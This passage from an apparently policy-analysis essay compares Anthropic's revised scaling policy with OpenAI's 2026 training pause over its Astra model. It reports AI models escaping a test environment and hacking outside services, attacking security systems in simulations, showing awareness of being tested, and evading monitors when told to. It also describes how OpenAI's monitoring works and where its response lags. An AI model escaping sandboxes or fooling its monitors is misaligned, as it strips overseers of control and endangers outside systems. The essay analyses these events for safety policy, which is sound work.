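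But the argument relies on RAND's doubts about SL5, which don't show that SL4, roughly the level Anthropic now recommends, is unachievable. SL5 had some relevance, because Version 2.2 allowed that models able to accelerate AI progress dramatically might need more than its ASL-4 security. Even so, an SL4 rule might have meant a considerably shorter pause than Karnofsky's worst case.

Karnofsky also argues that a company pausing alone would achieve little. Some companies close behind would treat the pause as an opportunity. Politicians would think the company was crying wolf, because in the grey zone nobody can prove that the risk is either low or high. He adds that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, and that a company loses that position by dropping out.

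For theft, a rough calculation supports him. Suppose four developers have equally dangerous models, and thieves have the invented 2% monthly chance of stealing each one. Over five months, the chance that they steal at least one is 33%. If one developer cuts its own monthly chance to 0.2%, the total falls only to 27%. If all four do so, it falls to 4%. But if one developer is far ahead, no other model is worth as much to a thief, and that developer's own security cuts the chance that someone steals a model of that strength from 9.6% to 1%. This is a good reason for Anthropic's decision to keep its promise to delay when it has a clear lead.

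The most uncomfortable part of Karnofsky's case is that the old rule put pressure on how Anthropic judged its tests. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to stop, which would badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments. Outsiders can't check that, but a senior employee has little reason to invent the pressure.

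Karnofsky also thinks the old rule had stopped motivating people. ASL-3 had created urgency because parts of it were difficult but possible. Faced with ASL-4, staff could try long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline never came. He compares this to running, where someone trying to beat a personal record will run faster than someone trying to beat the world record.

Karnofsky's account also helps explain why Anthropic excluded insiders from ASL-3 in May 2025. Some staff had thought the standard was meant to stop even technically sophisticated colleagues with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met without the bandwidth limits. This suggests the company was working towards a security standard without agreeing on what it required.

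### The critics

Many of the critics who replied to Karnofsky on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, were angrier about the broken promise than about the new policy. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The critic also argued that a rule its author can rewrite at any time leaves out the most important condition, whether the leadership still wants to pause.

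Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. He points out that the policy always allowed for revision, and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of the idea he had helped METR develop. The critic had also quoted an earlier defence of the policy by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. Hubinger replied that he had been describing what its text required. He added that such policies had always depended on becoming regulation, which he now thought extremely unlikely.

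The critic and Karnofsky largely agree on the cost of security. The critic had long maintained that no company could withstand state-backed hackers while competing at the frontier, and that Anthropic would change its ASL-4 rule before it had to comply. In the critic's view, building the necessary infrastructure would halt frontier training for months, if not years. Employees had dismissed this. The critic thinks their confidence misled others, including people who supported racing against China because they assumed China could not steal the resulting models.

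Karnofsky wants policies to set goals that companies can reach. The critic thinks conditional promises have failed as a strategy and wants people to campaign for direct limits on AI development instead. Karnofsky replied that he had seen even less political support for such limits.

Williams and Freund reached a milder verdict in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI. Their first reaction was rather negative, and they still think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because a company that breaks a promise to pause attracts far more attention than one that admits in a report that the risk is high. They also fear that other developers will weaken their own policies without adding the new reports.

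But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, partly because the old policy had an exception for careless rivals. They preferred an honest policy to one that the company would not follow, and they welcomed the reports on internal models. By their account, Anthropic used to start from strong protection, which it could weaken if rivals did not match it. It now starts from weaker protection, which it strengthens if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

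This change of starting point matters a great deal for security that takes years to build. If Anthropic waits for evidence that its rivals have reached SL4 before committing to it, and its rivals do the same, nobody commits. A promise to match others can speed up the adoption of inexpensive safeguards, but it is a poor way to get companies to adopt safeguards that require constructing a building.

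### Which triggers the objection defeats

Lead time is the strongest part of Karnofsky's argument and also the best reason to start early. A developer that had begun the five-year work in September 2023, when Anthropic published its first policy, would finish in September 2028. If it crossed a threshold in February 2028, the pause would last seven months instead of three years. The SL5 task force takes this approach, asking developers to prepare now so that they can decide later whether to use SL5.

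A rule could also separate these steps by requiring developers to start building the security when forecasts showed that a threshold might be a few years away, and to have it working when a model reached that threshold. The duty to start building would never stop a training run. Its cost would be mostly staff, design work and contracts, and some of that spending would be wasted if the danger never came. Anthropic's roadmap resembles such a duty but is not binding. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals. The old policy's figure of 5–10% of employees would be an obvious starting point.

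The objection hardly applies to rules at the level of SL3. Anthropic has kept its ASL-3 protections, and nobody in this dispute argues that they made it uncompetitive. It could therefore have kept a narrower pause rule, under which it would not train models that need ASL-3 security unless that security was working. As long as the protections held, the rule would have placed almost no burden on the company. Williams and Freund point out that it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even its remaining unconditional commitments. Karnofsky might answer that rigid promises tend to backfire, for instance if one control failed for a day in the middle of a run. But the old policy already allowed interim measures in such cases, so his argument did not require Anthropic to withdraw as much as it did.

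At the highest levels, the objection defeats a rule that binds only one company. That company would probably rewrite the rule when the time came, as Anthropic did two years early. If the same rule bound all the leading developers, a pause would no longer give the lead to a careless rival. Karnofsky accepts that slowing down might be right if the others could be relied on to do the same, but he doubts they could.

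A shared rule would not make the security easier to build. If no developer was ready, all of them would have to stop. A national law would also leave foreign developers free to continue, which is a serious problem when the thieves the law is meant to stop may work for a foreign state. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he wants legislation to slow the leading companies, including speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A slower pace would leave more time to build security, even if the law didn't mention weights.

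The pressure on test results would remain under any rule with serious consequences for crossing the threshold, and might be worse under a law with fines. Having someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed the threshold could partly relieve it. Putting security in place early could also help, because the pressure is greatest on the least prepared developers, while those whose security already works would lose little by admitting that a model had crossed the threshold.

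Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had since paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Pausing releases keeps a model away from customers, but it does not protect the weights on the company's servers unless the company also improves their security.

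## OpenAI's 2026 training pause over its Astra model

Anthropic had dropped its pause rule by the summer of 2026, but OpenAI still had one. That August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks and was holding back a larger run. It also said that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. The case is useful evidence on whether a developer will slow its own training when its policy says it should, but weaker evidence on weight security, because most of OpenAI's measures were meant to contain the model.

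### From the July incident to the September release

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could restart.

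On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it would delay the release.

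OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August. It said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant number of Astra and cyber-related workloads were still on hold.

The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September. The company had held back runs of this size for future versions of Astra, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. By then it had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

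These dates suggest that the two-week pause was not simply a response to the Astra finding. OpenAI wrote about the pause in the past tense on 18 August, 11 days after it announced the finding. Unless OpenAI was rounding up to two weeks, the pause began by 4 August, before the company had reached its conclusion about Astra. *Path to Astra* also says the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to harden the training infrastructure. Axios reported that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference in the week of the finding that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

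The incident therefore probably caused the two-week pause, while the finding led to the extra restrictions on Astra. Both seem to have contributed to the longer hold on the large run. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That may be true of the safeguards as a whole, but it is hard to believe of the two-week pause.

### What OpenAI required before work could resume

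OpenAI did not publish a single checklist for restarting. Its posts describe several requirements:

- Workloads that run code written by a model, or other untrusted code, need stronger sandboxes, meaning environments isolated from everything else.
- Riskier workloads need enough network isolation that breaking into one of them does not by itself open a path to the internet or to other internal networks.
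- Staff must monitor all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. For Astra, this covers every use with tools.
- Before the largest run could proceed, OpenAI wanted smaller training runs and tests to check the model's behaviour, validate the safeguards and provide more evidence of alignment.
- Astra had to pass alignment tests, followed by a period of restricted use, before more staff could use it as a coding agent.

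OpenAI also removed vulnerable shared services, cut standing privileges and began using its own models to attack the new defences. It moved safety and alignment research into the secured environments first.

The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A dangerous action could therefore continue for about an hour after it was first detected. That is long enough to copy a one-terabyte model four times over the hypothetical 10-gigabit-per-second connection used earlier, so OpenAI also needs controls that block a transfer without waiting for a person.

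OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure. It estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors (running the model, as opposed to adjusting its weights). Monitoring would therefore add less than 20% to the cost of training, because inference is only part of that cost. For example, if a reinforcement learning run costs $100 million and 60% of that pays for generating the model's answers, monitoring all of them would add about $12 million.

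Forlini reported that experts told Fortune the computing used to investigate the July hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Lost research time may have cost far more. At the $4.6 million a day estimated for the chips training the imaginary model Heron, two idle weeks would cost about $64 million. OpenAI's actual loss may have been quite different because it kept smaller training runs and customer-facing work going.

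### Whether the rule worked as written

The table compares what OpenAI did with what its framework required.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What its framework required |
|---|---|---|
| July | Stopped risky uses of its most advanced models in research clusters | No specific halt; this was a response to the incident |
| Probably by 4 August | Began the two-week pause in reinforcement learning | No halt for models rated below Critical |
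| 7 August | Announced the Astra finding and paused work that did not meet its new requirements | A halt to further development until it had specified Critical safeguards |
| 18 August | Kept the largest run on hold while it gathered evidence about safeguards and alignment | Sufficient safeguards during development; OpenAI said its new approach went beyond the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run | Sufficient safeguards; OpenAI did not publish the assessment behind the restart |
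| 3 September | Released Astra | Sufficient safeguards, as judged by the company's leadership |

The rule's timing was fairly good. OpenAI acted within a day of its conclusion and didn't wait for proof that Astra was Critical. A rule triggered by release would have required nothing until 3 September, almost four weeks later. But OpenAI based its conclusion on tests from the previous few days and has not said what earlier checkpoints could do, so nobody outside the company knows how long Astra had been this dangerous. If it crossed the threshold in June, its weights lacked the extra protection for the rest of June and all of July.

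OpenAI also did not halt all development of Astra. On 18 August, some training and testing already met the new requirements and was going ahead. OpenAI could argue that it had specified the safeguards, which would satisfy a literal reading of the halt rule. However, it said it had "defined and started implementing" the requirements over the weeks since the incident. The framework had set out only the kinds of safeguards that OpenAI expected to need and included no security standard for Critical models.

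OpenAI had a rule about when to stop, but it worked out much of what it needed to do next after July. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 version, had pointed to this weakness, arguing that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally did not say how much assurance its safeguards had to provide. The review also called the planned safeguards against misaligned models inadequate, and OpenAI spent much of August strengthening them.

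Writing the standard late did not cause a long pause, because OpenAI could make many of the changes in weeks. It could not have constructed a secure building or developed a new chip that quickly. If the Critical standard had required SL5, OpenAI would have faced the multi-year pause that Karnofsky expected for Anthropic.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI published no test scores on 7 August, but gave details in September in *Path to Astra*, and in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The score was partly suspect because Astra had probably seen some of the flaws in its training data. In one case, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one that it recalled.

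OpenAI then tested both models on 20 newer flaws, which became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws.

In the most relevant tests, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it for safety but did not contribute ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts later realised that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found a way to take over a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account in under 12 hours.

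Irregular, an outside company, also found a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI's Critical threshold requires either working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" or new attack strategies that a model can plan and carry out by itself against hardened targets. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many", so OpenAI could probably have defended a lower rating. That it chose the higher one supports letting developers judge themselves. But OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, after the large run had restarted and two days before the release, when doing so had much smaller consequences for the company than it would have had at the start of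 August.

### Which measures protect the weights

OpenAI added protection against weight theft. On 7 August it listed "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" among its new controls, and the system card later mentioned encryption and tighter access controls for Astra's checkpoints. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also lists checkpoint encryption among the steps the company took for internal development. Several other measures also make theft harder, though that is not their main purpose.

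| Measure | Effect on a misbehaving model | Effect on someone trying to steal the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training and tests | Makes harmful actions less likely | None |
| Monitoring of reasoning and tool use | Detects harmful actions | Helps only if the thief works through the model, or the model copies its own weights |
| Stronger sandboxes | Keep the model inside its test environment | Make it harder to move from that environment to the rest of the network |
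| Network isolation and limits on outgoing traffic | Keep the model off the internet | Make the weights harder to reach and send out |
| Fewer standing privileges, better security logs | Limit what a model can reach | Give an intruder fewer useful accounts and leave more traces |
| Encrypted checkpoints and tighter access | Make it harder for a model to copy itself | Protect stored copies directly |
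| Detection of attempts to copy weights, insider-risk programme | Detection may catch a model copying itself | Protect against outsiders and employees |

The measures in the last row come from the system card, which does not give the dates when OpenAI introduced them. Some may be much older than Astra.

OpenAI's framework already required encryption for High models, and OpenAI had been treating models as High for cyberattacks since February 2026. In August it may have added a stronger form of encryption, or it may have been implementing an existing requirement. Encrypting a checkpoint protects only the stored file. The machines that train or run the model normally have to decrypt the weights, so an intruder who controls those machines or has the key can still copy them.

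The August and September posts and the system card's security section don't give a security level or specify which attackers the controls should stop. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed how many people could access Astra's weights, or whether it encrypted copies made before August. These disclosures therefore don't show whether OpenAI trained Astra at SL2, SL3 or a higher level, or whether the pause changed the level.

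OpenAI's main account of the danger, in *Path to Astra*, describes two pathways to severe harm: malicious people using the model, and the model acting without authorisation. It doesn't include theft, though stolen weights would let malicious people use the model without most of the protections OpenAI built against misuse. Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for Sol, but a thief could train the model to stop refusing.

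Containing a model and preventing theft overlap where the model might help to steal its own weights. OpenAI tested Astra on 22 targets inspired by software in its internal systems. Astra broke into ten, including a program that controls outgoing traffic, while Sol broke into one. OpenAI says its security does not depend on these programs alone, but the result is a good reason to strengthen the systems around a model like Astra during training.

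### Outside assessments

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for handling future safety concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In her view, pacing AI development means that developers take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they choose to or have to, rather than accept a fixed delay.

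Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI's effort was legitimate, but that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. He also said that without a pause, more of OpenAI's researchers would have left. If so, the pause had a commercial benefit as well as a cost, and OpenAI might be less willing to repeat it when its staff are less worried.

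Others were more critical. Forlini wrote that the new controls were hard to judge while OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the July incident. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring", and OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored all its training and inference with tools. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, notes that lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill at the time.

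Anthropic, by contrast, said four days before OpenAI's fuller account that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. The two companies may both have been right, since their models and defences differed, but outsiders could not check because each company judged its own security.

The Astra case does not prove that self-regulation works, mainly because OpenAI judged its own safeguards. The company's leadership has the final say, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, and it based its decision to release Astra on an internal safeguards report, of which OpenAI published only a summary. Outside companies tested Astra's abilities and its resistance to misuse, but OpenAI reported no outside test of whether someone could steal the weights.

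People who would normally make these judgments were also leaving OpenAI. Axios listed the company's head of safety systems among several recent departures. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

The evidence for restarting training had limits. In a simulated version of the test that led to the July incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. But in other simulated tasks, Astra's reasoning was more than three times as likely as Sol's to show awareness of being tested. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. OpenAI cautioned that a model isn't proven reliable just because no failures have been observed.

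The pause also meant giving up much less progress than the one Anthropic had wanted to avoid. At the rate METR found, the length of task that AI can handle grows by about 9% in two weeks and roughly triples in six months. OpenAI showed that a leading developer will slow some training for weeks after a public embarrassment, when its competitors face similar scrutiny. Pausing for many months because of test results alone would be a much harder decision.

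The early start probably did little to reduce the risk of theft for Astra itself. At the invented theft rates used earlier, having better security four weeks before release lowers that risk by less than two percentage points. Future versions of Astra should benefit more, because the new protections can cover their weights from the start of training.

### Changes to OpenAI's rules since August

Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI said on 18 August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI planned to introduce alignment and security safeguards earlier in development and to raise its standards when it scales up post-training.

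OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI called that an aspiration. The training run itself would trigger the requirement, whether or not a test had raised alarm. The requirement would protect the weights only if the safety case had to cover theft.

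OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into effect. Its *Safety* news page shows no revised Preparedness Framework among the posts from 7 October to 9 November. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline environments for training and testing, which OpenAI had used its strongest models to attack. Offline environments also make theft harder, so they may turn out to be the most useful change for weight security. But the sections of *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's overview of 18 November, are still about sandboxes during research, alignment tests and monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.
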